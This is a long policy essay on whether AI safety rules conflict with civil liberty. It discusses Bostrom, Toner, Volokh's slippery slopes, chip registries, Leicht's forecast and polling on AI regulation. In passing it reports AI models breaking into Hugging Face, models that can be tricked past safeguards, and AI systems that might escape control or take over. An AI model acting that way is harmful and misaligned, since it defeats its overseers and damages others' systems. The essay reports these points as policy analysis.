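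Michaelsen (2006), in *Balancing Civil Liberties Against National Security?*, objects that a stronger state may protect people from terrorists while leaving them less secure against the state itself. A stronger state also moves decisions from the legislature to the executive. Analysts can include the risk from the state in the graph by counting abuse by officials as part of expected harm. On the invented figures, 6 units of expected abuse would raise identity checks from 35 to 41 and put licensing back among the unbeaten policies. This assumes that licensing adds no expected abuse of its own, but licensing officials could abuse their powers too. The next section discusses how far such powers tend to grow after a government adopts them.

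### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a situation in which every moderate rule fails. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world where physicists have discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. In any large population a few people would use it, and governments would have to stop every one of them.

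He concluded that a civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to survive inventions like this, and that in some scenarios it would need the surveillance before the invention. On the graph, a black ball means that testing and identity checks would leave expected harm almost as high as having no rule, and only a policy with an enormous burden would bring it down.

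The argument depends on people continuing to invent and on the urn containing a black ball, though Bostrom did not claim to know whether it does. It also depends on the world staying in what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts or solve shared problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that someone would choose destruction. He recognised that worldwide surveillance could also serve a tyranny.

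AI could bring such a technology closer if it let an amateur make a pandemic virus, as Amodei fears. The 2025 laboratory experiment with novices did not show that AI could do this, though the models have improved since.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says Bostrom's paper is probably her least favourite on existential risk. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025), she tells people who ask what she would do about a black ball that humanity is probably doomed anyway if black balls are real. She complains that many safety researchers focus on remedies for black balls and neglect the damage those remedies would do in a world without black balls. She suspects that many dangerous technologies are dark grey, meaning the harm they do depends on how society handles them.

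Her first answer does not refute Bostrom, who could say that a small chance of survival under surveillance is better than none. The point about grey balls is stronger. A government that mistakes a grey ball for a black one will accept an extreme burden when a moderate rule would have worked, and it will build a surveillance system that Michaelsen would count as a danger in itself.

### Building defences first

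In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that some technologies help attackers and others help defenders, and that people should deliberately speed up the ones that help defenders. He called this "d/acc", in which the d stands for defence, among other things, and meant it as an alternative to speeding up all technology. His examples included better ventilation and faster vaccines against pandemics, and more secure software against hackers. He thought societies that can defend themselves easily need a central authority less, so defensive technology would protect freedom as well as lives.

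*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a "Use-Misuse Tradeoff". A company that makes its model forget virology may hinder bioterrorists, but it also hinders students and the scientists who fight disease. The paper also discusses adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them. It illustrates this with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets.

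1. The company makes staff contact details harder to find, so the criminal has fewer people to write to.
2. It trains its staff and installs warning tools, so fewer emails succeed.
3. It plants false documents on its servers, so whatever the criminal steals is worth less.

None of these steps restricts anybody's lawful use of AI. In the invented example, suppose that defences halve the expected harm under every policy. Testing then leaves 22.5 units of harm with a burden of 5 percent, which is less harm and less burden than identity checks without defences. Identity checks with defences leave 17.5 units and beat the old ban. The whole curve moves toward the ideal corner, though people must still choose a point on it. Someone who would accept 1.5 units of harm to spare one percent of lawful uses, and who used to prefer identity checks, would now choose testing.

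But defences take time to build, especially against new viruses, and somebody has to pay for them. A better vaccine also does little about an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Bernardi and colleagues therefore present adaptation as a complement to limits on the models themselves. Buterin also made some allowance for this in a follow-up essay of January 2025. He wrote that if liability rules proved too weak, he would favour a way for the world to cut its available computing power sharply for a year or two to gain time.

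### Toner on central control

Toner's larger complaint is that people treat the argument over AI safety as a contest between those who love technology and those who fear it. Most of the safety advocates she knows are enthusiastic early adopters who are comfortable with risky bets. She thinks critics are really objecting to stasis, Virginia Postrel's term in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) for a preference for stability and central control. Postrel's alternative was dynamism, meaning open-ended experiment and competition.

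Several safety proposals look stasist to Toner. Besides Bostrom's surveillance, she lists nonproliferation policies, the assumption that the world is safer with fewer leading AI projects (perhaps only one), and the 2023 campaign to license the training of frontier models. She helped run two workshops on licensing that August, and the participants concluded that it was not feasible, at least at the time.

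Her criticism doesn't make her an opponent of safety work. She argues that AI could prevent a dynamic future if a few people use it to seize power, if AI systems take over, or if humans gradually give up control. But she also thinks a society that avoids those outcomes by concentrating power has not succeeded.

She says she has no full solution. She borrows five principles from Postrel: good rules let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways, allow lasting and enforceable commitments, protect criticism and competition, and leave room for groups to set more specific rules of their own. She uses these principles to support transparency, whistleblower protections, independent audits and open models. California's SB 53 fits this approach fairly well, although legislators dropped the audits. The federal reviews of 2026 fit it badly because officials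 keep the terms of the commitments secret, so nobody can rely on them.

Toner makes one exception, for frontier models with open weights, which she thinks should face "some precautionary friction" before release. The concession is important because it means she too would accept a burden on lawful publishers for the sake of safety. She differs from supporters of licensing mainly over how large that burden should be and who should be in charge of it.

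### Facts that decide whether a conflict is real

The size of the risk matters most. The person described earlier, who would accept 1.5 units of harm to spare one percent of lawful uses, chose identity checks. If every harm in the original table were ten times larger, the same person should choose the ban. If every harm were half as large, testing would be enough, and if every harm were a tenth as large, having no rule would be best. So Andreessen and the signatories of the pause letter could value freedom equally and still want opposite policies, because he thinks the chance of losing control of AI is negligible and they do not. The risk that counts is marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds, since a rule on AI cannot prevent harm people could do without AI.

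The balance between attack and defence can remove a conflict. A ban takes a model away from defenders as well as attackers. If that meant a ban left 60 units of harm instead of 20, testing and identity checks would each be safer than a ban and leave more freedom, so nobody would have a reason to want the ban. Hugging Face ran into a small version of this problem when the guardrails on closed models blocked its analysis of a break-in. In biology, if Amodei is right that attackers gain more than defenders, the harm left by a ban stays low and the conflict remains. Safety and freedom could therefore conflict over a model in one field but not in another.

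Precision matters because a badly aimed rule restricts lawful users without stopping many unlawful ones. If identity checks restricted 70 percent of lawful uses, they would no longer be better than general licensing, and a cautious government would have to choose between two heavy burdens. The June 2026 order was badly aimed in this way because, although it covered only foreign nationals, Americans lost access to the models too.

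A precise rule can also become imprecise as technology gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability will therefore cover more small developers over time, and eventually perhaps individuals. If legislators instead raise the threshold as the frontier advances, the burden stays on a few large companies, but the rule stops covering models that were dangerous enough to regulate a few years earlier, leaving only defences to deal with them.

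## Whether one restriction leads to the next

Many opponents of AI safety rules object less to the first rule than to the ones they expect to follow it. Andreessen thinks that any framework for suppressing the worst content will grow. In May 2026, a Washington Examiner contributor made the same prediction about AI models, writing that if the White House gave way now, it would probably enact "even harsher regulations" when more powerful models arrived.

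In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) explains when it makes sense to fear that one restriction will lead to the next. He defines a slippery slope as a situation where decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Critics of slippery slope arguments usually reply that society can accept A and draw the line before B. Volokh answers that the people who draw the next line may not be those who wanted to stop at A.

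### A cheaper next step

Some rules make later ones cheaper. Volokh imagines a proposal to put police cameras on street lamps, followed by one to add face recognition and keep the recordings permanently. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want only cameras and 60 percent want the whole system. Suppose also that 30 percent of the last two groups would vote no because cameras cost too much.

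| Voters | Share (%) | Yes to cameras alone | Yes to the whole system at once | Yes to the additions once cameras are up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Want no cameras | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Want cameras alone | 20 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Want the whole system | 60 | 42 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 42 | 60 |

Voters would accept the whole camera system in two steps even though they would reject it in one, and nobody has changed their mind about privacy. The people who wanted only cameras have helped bring about the result they most oppose. Opponents of gun registration reason the same way, because officials could use a register to find which houses to search if they later banned guns.

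A registry of AI chips could also lead to further restrictions. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) recommends that governments track existing chips, require new ones to report their location and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, but in this paper he asks governments only to keep the option of a halt. He writes that the infrastructure needed to slow AI development is "largely the same as the infrastructure required to halt it".

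Barnett considers that an advantage. Someone who would accept a slowdown but not a halt should see it as a problem, and doesn't have to guess the next step. Barnett also worked on the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a staged plan for building up to a halt. Volokh thinks it can be rational to presume against even minor proposals from a group known to want much broader ones.

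A registry would still leave most of the work required by the draft treaty undone. Governments would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored buildings, inspect them and persuade China to do the same. The registry would also carry risks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions that companies might try to capture the regulator and that the stored information might attract bad actors.

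### Attitudes, attention and political power

A first rule may also change what people think is normal. Volokh explains in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people who have no time to study a question often take the law as evidence of what is right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court approved tracking the telephone numbers a person dials. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, people argued about whether web pages were like telephone numbers, and few asked whether the Court had been right.

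Voters who hear that officials test AI models before release may likewise come to assume that releasing one without official approval is reckless. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest on complicated subjects where few people have firm views, which describes model testing well. He expects it to be weaker where the public sees a law as a deal between special interests, so AI companies' spending on the midterm elections may have reduced it.

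Other changes are too small for most people to notice. If an agency lowered the computing threshold for its AI rules a little every year, reporters would soon lose interest and most voters would defer to the institutions they usually trust. After ten years, the rules could cover far more developers. In *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*, Volokh also describes the reverse, in which some people oppose every tax increase, so a government may find one large increase easier to pass than ten small ones. AI policy currently looks more like taxation, because well-funded groups contest almost every bill. In another instalment for Reason, Volokh calls this kind of slope plausible but "far from" certain.

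A rule can also change who has political power. Volokh points out in *Political Power Slippery Slopes* that staff of a new agency tend to favour broadening the law they enforce. A licensing system for AI would also support a testing industry that profits from more tests. A restriction can shrink the opposition as well. Volokh illustrates this with handgun owners, but his figures apply equally well to people who run open-weight models. Suppose half of voters run them, and 80 percent of those users oppose a ban, compared with 25 percent of everyone else. Total opposition is then 52.5 percent. If burdensome paperwork cuts the users to 40 percent of voters, opposition falls to 47 percent.

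Without regulation, the same arithmetic works in the other direction. If users grow to 60 percent of voters, opposition to a ban rises to 58 percent. Barnett worries about this and lists public dependence on AI and the growing influence of AI companies among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain the technology.

### Controls that have to tighten

Some people who never wanted a rule will still want the government to enforce it. Volokh's example is a voter who would rather keep marijuana legal but thinks a ban everyone ignores is worse than a strict one. If an AI rule is easy to evade, voters like this will support a stricter version.

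Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026 that nonproliferation rules for AI would be easy to evade. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan define that word by three marks:

- The measure restricts people because of harm that officials expect, before any harm has happened.
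- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure with more of these marks needs a stronger justification. California's SB 53 does fairly well on this test because a legislature passed it and it mostly requires disclosure. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 had all three marks. Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every control. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure if officials do it well, and limits on chip exports a modest one.

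Kapoor and Narayanan argue that one restriction on AI can lead to the next. In their view, AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, because the techniques are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months. A government that only wants to give defenders a few months to prepare can stop at mild controls. One that wants to keep a capability from the public has to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed models, and may end up deciding which research people can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan expect governments to make similar demands about every later technology with both good and bad uses.

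Barnett thinks AI does have a physical bottleneck, which is chips. A few factories make virtually all the advanced ones, and a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 of them to train a frontier model. But a handful of chips can run the finished model, so controlling chips does little once someone has released a dangerous model. The bottleneck also weakens with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold to sixtyfold each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, the threshold in SB 53, would take 10^24 in roughly one to four years.

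He concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would have to restrict some AI research if they wanted the limits to last more than a few months. His opponents agree with this conclusion. To enforce the research limits, he suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, but admits this would fail if they moved to a country that refused to cooperate. He doesn't propose stopping them from moving, though someone else might propose it.

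Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who want extraordinary controls where they would stop. Would they restrict open-weight models, require approval for each new release, or limit where researchers may travel? Kapoor and Narayanan write that if advocates can't answer, it is reasonable to expect their demands to keep growing.

Some advocates of restrictions have said where they would stop. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, require approval between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller projects alone. OpenAI's gpt-oss took about five times the upper limit, so nobody could train a new model of that size, though people could keep using existing models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) is much more cautious about restrictions and would target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.

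Stated limits help voters judge what an advocate wants, but Volokh's point that other people may draw the next line still applies. An advocate can sincerely promise not to seek a threshold below 10^24 operations and still have no say when a later government sets it at 10^22.

### Leicht on how security controls would grow

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down* (August 2026), expects frightened officials to do most of the tightening. He describes three stages.

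1. Officials have no clear legal authority, but they tell developers that they want a say in releases. Developers agree, partly because they fear something worse. Leicht thought the United States had reached this stage when he wrote.
2. The government discourages open-weight models through purchasing rules and quiet pressure on the companies that host them. The National Security Agency gains influence because it decides which models the government reviews. Officials don't need to block a model when they can take longer over the tests and return a call on Monday instead of Friday.
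3. A president uses export laws and the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to turn an AI company into something close to a government body.

In his account, each incident adds a restriction. Officials overreach at first, critics make them soften the measure, and some of it stays. He expects loud criticism, but he thinks many other people will applaud each step because they see a clear risk and are glad someone is acting.

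Governments have failed to control a technology before, most obviously encryption. Leicht thinks encryption was too elusive to control, and protesters in the 1990s could print an encryption program on a T-shirt. AI companies, by contrast, depend on enormous data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. A government could also use the best AI to monitor chips and watch for rival projects, so its control might last. This argument is convincing for the companies that train frontier models but less so for published weights. People can copy those as they copied encryption software, even if the largest models need a data centre to run.

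Only part of his forecast has come true since August. Officials have kept their review framework secret, as he feared, but it doesn't cover open-weight models, and Americans can still download Chinese ones.

Leicht thinks the security case is too strong to oppose directly, so he wants to spread power more widely. He would keep civilian agencies involved, pass a modest law soon and build up third-party evaluators, who test models independently of developers and the government. If these evaluators are better at testing than the NSA, the intelligence agencies can't claim that only they understand the models.

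### Thiel and world government

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, takes the argument furthest. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, whose rise begins the end times in Christian prophecy. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes the recordings. Thiel expected the Antichrist to want to stop all science, talk constantly about Armageddon and gain power by promising "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament. He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, he said, they argue for world government. He thought parts of the system already existed in tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance.

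Thiel doesn't dismiss the risk of catastrophe. Arc quotes him as saying that the question "one world or not" is in a sense the same as "antichrist or Armageddon", so he sees danger on both sides. But his hostility to regulation has hardened. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that in Nashville in autumn 2026 he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using fear of AI to become more popular. By then Amodei had called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Musk had publicly supported him.

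Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, accepts that the theology may be sincere but notes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. He also objects that the theory prevents debate, because nobody can discuss whether a rule is well designed if every rule serves the Antichrist. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel thinks the Antichrist is someone like this AI doomer* points out that Thiel once funded Yudkowsky. Thiel also oversimplifies Bostrom, whose case for worldwide surveillance was conditional on a technology that may not exist.

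Thiel's business interests don't make him wrong about world government. The columnist Ross Douthat raised a more serious problem when he suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's technology. A company that sells surveillance tools to governments lowers the cost of the next step in the way Volokh described.

Thiel's fear doesn't depend on theology. The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that whoever ran strict controls on the world's computing power would necessarily hold great power. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes closest to what Thiel describes. Its executive council would begin with only the United States and China, and its members could disrupt dangerous projects elsewhere. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk"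 but think the present course is riskier. They also say the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

### Which powers grew and which shrank

One restriction may follow another without being caused by it, because more capable models could prompt both. The evidence for a link would be stronger if the later measure relied on the earlier one, for instance if officials searched a registry or an agency lobbied for wider powers. A fair count would also include restrictions that did not lead to others. Volokh notes that England, New York City and Australia confiscated guns after registering them, but says it is impossible to be sure that registration helped cause the confiscations.

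Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of safety powers that governments later cut back. American officials restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some, but court rulings and action by the executive branch eventually undid the restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have banned all bomb-making information from the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. But Americans accepted the growth in FBI surveillance that followed a wave of terrorist attacks with dynamite.

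So far, legislators in California, New York and Colorado have mostly weakened their AI rules, and the European Union has moved to delay part of its own. President Trump revoked a Biden administration order that required developers to share safety test results with the government.

Executive power has grown. The Commerce Department used existing export powers to impose controls on Anthropic ten days after Trump ordered a voluntary review. The timing suggests that the review led to the controls, but officials didn't need an AI safety rule in place first.

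The demands of AI companies fit the theory better. Anthropic asked for "narrowly-targeted" regulation in October 2024 and endorsed California's disclosure law in 2025. Open's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed". Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that demands would grow in this way. But Amodei linked his proposals to the speed of AI progress, which would explain his change of position without a slippery slope.

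### When a rule comes late

Delay can lead to harsher rules too. In *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months. It warned that otherwise they might adopt "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampered progress without preventing harm. When the eighteen months ended in April 2026, there was no federal law on frontier models, and the export controls on Anthropic's models followed in June.

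The Biden order that Trump scrapped had required developers to report whether people could trick their models into bypassing safeguards, the kind of weakness that led to the June controls. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) cites a source familiar with the dispute who thought an agreed scale for the severity of such weaknesses might have prevented the controls. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives told Politico the improvised system was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, blamed earlier "dismissiveness" for leaving the government without preparation or experts.

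Khan was defending his own administration's approach, and the Axios source was anonymous. An earlier framework might also have given officials a quicker way to block the models, but the lack of one didn't protect developers' freedom. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht calls the attempt to block every AI rule "a stalling game, but a losing game". Leicht adds that Congress tends to hand more power to the executive when it legislates in a hurry, as it did with the PATRIOT Act after the September 11 attacks.

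Barnett makes a technical version of the argument. If chips spread widely before governments start tracking them, any later limit will require inspections of much smaller operators. If somebody trains a dangerous model in the meantime, governments will have to monitor how people run models as well as how companies train them. Even if he is wrong about the danger, anyone who thinks strict controls are likely eventually has a reason to want mild ones early.

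Volokh accepts that a slope can be slippery in both directions. He also describes a "slippery slope inefficiency," in which a modest rule that most people like fails because some of them fear it will lead to another. His remedy is a right that courts will enforce against the later measure, so that people can accept the earlier one with less worry. Montana's Right to Compute Act could reassure people in this way, but the legislature could repeal it. A Supreme Court ruling that model weights are speech would be much harder to undo, but it could prevent the government from stopping the release of a model as dangerous as the ones Barnett fears.

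## What the wording does to public opinion

Campaigners often try to turn people against a rule by presenting it as a loss of freedom. Since the 1990s, political scientists have been testing how well such wording works. Their best-known experiments concern guns, protest and terrorism. The tests on AI rules are newer and mostly set safety against innovation.

### How a frame is supposed to work

A frame can change people's answer to a question without changing any of their beliefs, by making one consideration, such as liberty or public safety, weigh more in their judgment. Ordinary persuasion changes what people believe, for instance by showing them that tests catch dangerous models.

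Researchers often describe the effect of wording with a weighted sum. Each consideration has a value, meaning how good or bad the policy looks in that respect, and a weight, meaning how much the consideration counts. Suppose a voter thinks compulsory testing of AI models would help public safety (+4) and harm the freedom to build (−3). If the two count equally, her attitude is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5, so she mildly supports the rule. An advertisement about liberty might raise the weight of freedom to 0.6. Her attitude is then 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2, and she opposes the rule without having learned anything about testing.

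The sum also predicts whose opinion will be hard to change. Someone who thinks the rule improves safety without reducing freedom will support it however they weigh the two, so a liberty frame should work only on people who already believe the rule reduces freedom.

### A Klan rally and concealed handguns

Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. The stories did not change how readily ideas about speech or order came to mind, but they changed how important people thought public order was. This supports the idea that framing works by changing how much weight people give to competing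 values. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, had the same result.

Guns are a harder test because most people already have firm opinions about them. Haider-Markel and Joslyn (2001), in *Gun Policy, Opinion, Tragedy, and Blame Attribution*, telephoned adults in Kansas in spring 1999 and asked about a law allowing people to carry concealed handguns. Before the question, a randomly chosen half heard that "law-abiding citizens have the right to protect themselves". The others heard that such laws threaten public safety because almost anyone could carry a gun almost anywhere, even onto school grounds. The estimated chance that a person would strongly oppose the law was 41 percent after the rights frame and 60 percent after the safety frame.

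Coppock (2017), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, puts the difference at 0.33 standard deviations, or a third of the typical spread in people's answers. When he repeated the experiment with 1,009 online participants in March 2015, he found a smaller effect of 0.21 in the same direction. Neither version included a group that heard no argument, so it is impossible to tell whether the argument about rights won people over or the one about school grounds put them off.

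In Kansas the wording changed opinions among Republicans, independents and people who knew little about politics. Haider-Markel and Joslyn explain that Republicans are torn between individual rights and public safety, whereas Democrats mostly favoured gun control already. This fits the weighted sum, but the evidence that Democrats resisted is thin. The estimated effect on Democrats was only about one standard error smaller than the effect on Republicans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

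A few weeks after that survey, two students murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado. Haider-Markel and Joslyn then asked 490 Kansans who or what was most to blame. With no prompt, 3.4 percent blamed guns or weak gun laws, compared with 16.9 percent of those who first heard that many people blamed weak gun laws. A similar remark about violent media raised the share blaming the media from 8.8 to 25.9 percent. The gun remark had a clear effect only on Democrats and the media remark mainly on Republicans and independents, so the wording mostly strengthened what people were already inclined to think. In every group, parents and family remained the most common answer.

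An appeal to liberty can also backfire. *The Paradoxical Effect of Speech-Suppressing Appeals to the First Amendment* (Canelo, Hansford and Nicholson, 2018) found that when people who had made a controversial remark cited free speech to silence their critics, survey respondents became more tolerant of the criticism.

### When people hear both sides

In a real campaign, people usually hear from both sides. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the effect of this in a 2007 study, in which people read different mixtures of arguments about either limits on urban growth or an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of an argument mattered more than how often people read it, and competing arguments changed each other's influence but did not remove it.

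Their later experiment on the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, is closer to the AI dispute. They gave 1,302 American adults messages about preventing terrorism, messages about lost civil liberties, both or neither. Coppock repeated the experiment in 2015 with 1,887 people online. The figures below show the change in support for the Act, in standard deviations, compared with people who read no messages. They are ranges because the researchers also varied the instructions for reading the messages.

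| Messages people read | Original experiment | 2015 repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security only | +0.33 to +0.43 | +0.20 to +0.32 |
| Civil liberties only | −0.38 to −0.45 | −0.18 to −0.40 |
| Both | −0.08 to +0.01 | −0.16 to +0.01 |

Each side's messages shifted opinion when people saw them alone, but roughly cancelled out when people saw both. Some messages included facts, such as that officials may search homes without the owner's knowledge, so the effect was probably part framing and part ordinary persuasion. Individuals may also have moved in opposite directions even though the average change was near zero. Still, a liberty argument against an AI law should have much less effect once supporters of the law answer it with an equally good argument about safety.

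### Threat and trust in government

The weight people give to liberty also varies with how frightened they are and how much they trust the government. In a national survey taken soon after the September 11 attacks, which Darren Davis and Brian Silver reported in a 2004 article, people who felt more threatened were less supportive of civil liberties. But people who distrusted the government were less willing to give up liberties for security, however threatened they felt. The survey did not manipulate fear or trust, so it can't show that either one caused the attitudes.

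Studies disagree on whether trust in government affects support for AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a national American survey from 2023, found that people who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulation, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which reports a much larger study of seven countries, found that trust in government made no difference. The wording of the questions may explain the disagreement. The American survey asked about slowing AI development and banning some advanced AI, which would give the government a power that people might fear. The larger study asked whether AI "requires regulation", which almost anyone could accept without trusting officials.

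### Tests of arguments about AI

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) comes closest to testing the arguments that politicians and investors actually use. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that has campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws. In January 2026 they surveyed almost 6,200 voters and showed them quotations without saying who wrote them.

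| Author | Main idea of the quotation | Voters who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican | AI works against the working man, "his liberty and his worth" | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must help its companies win by removing red tape | 35% |
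| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Only Hawley appealed to liberty by name, and he used it against AI companies. Andreessen's quotation divided voters almost evenly, with 31 percent disagreeing. The quotations differ in many ways, though, and few people would object to moral discernment, for example. Agreeing with a sentence is also different from changing one's mind because of it.

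The same survey included a randomised experiment about candidates. Each person learned that a Republican or Democratic candidate held one position on AI, then said whether it made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting liability for AI companies over harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not elsewhere. Toscano and Stone warn against taking people's reports of how they would vote too literally.

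Smaller studies help explain why some arguments fail. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where people recorded their reactions to two scripts, one for safety rules and one for techno-optimism. Participants did not believe many of the optimistic script's promises about health, food and the economy. The first safety script relied on warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei. These persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and both groups found catastrophe more plausible.

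Conservatives in these groups grudgingly accepted particular rules, such as incident reports and an off-switch, but distrusted "more regulation" as an idea. By contrast, *How The Gun Control Debate Stalls Policy Progress* reports an experiment suggesting that supporters of gun control do better in an abstract debate about safety and freedom than when they defend concrete proposals. This may be because many gun owners know exactly what they would lose under a concrete rule, whereas few voters expect to file an incident report about an AI model. Focus groups are too small to settle this, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds.

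Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports a test with 1,063 people in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. An evening's discussion can still change people's minds about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion at Harvard of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among newcomers to the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the self-described experts raised theirs and a fifth lowered it. The audience chose to come, and there was no comparison group.

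Facts may change public opinion more than wording does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, some of whom took orders from an AI manager. Working under the AI manager barely changed their views on using AI in government decisions, but factual information changed them significantly.

None of these tests compared people randomly chosen to hear an argument that AI safety rules threaten liberty with people who heard no argument. The best sign that such an argument could work on conservatives is their distrust of "more regulation". The evidence for liberty arguments against companies is slightly stronger, since more voters agreed with Hawley's quotation than with any of the three that praised AI or its builders. But Hawley also attacked a "rich and powerful elite", so resentment of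 wealth may explain the response as well as fear of domination does.

### What the polls find

Most people prefer safety to speed, in the United States and elsewhere. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people using a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature matters. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. That was about four times the effect of whether governments or companies were in charge, or whether the rules were national or international. The preference was especially strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too weak in China to rule out chance. Left-right ideology made no difference.

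American pollsters with no obvious stake in AI rules have found similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent thought it had done about the right amount and 8 percent thought it had done too much, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Among Democrats, 77 percent said "too little", as did 72 percent of independents, so the share among Republicans must have been well below 65 percent. In May, 77 percent of registered voters told Fox News that federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent, as Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*.

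Republican voters strongly support some AI rules when pollsters describe them. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Republican voters wanted compulsory independent testing of AI models, 17 percent voluntary testing and 12 percent none. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, released the poll.

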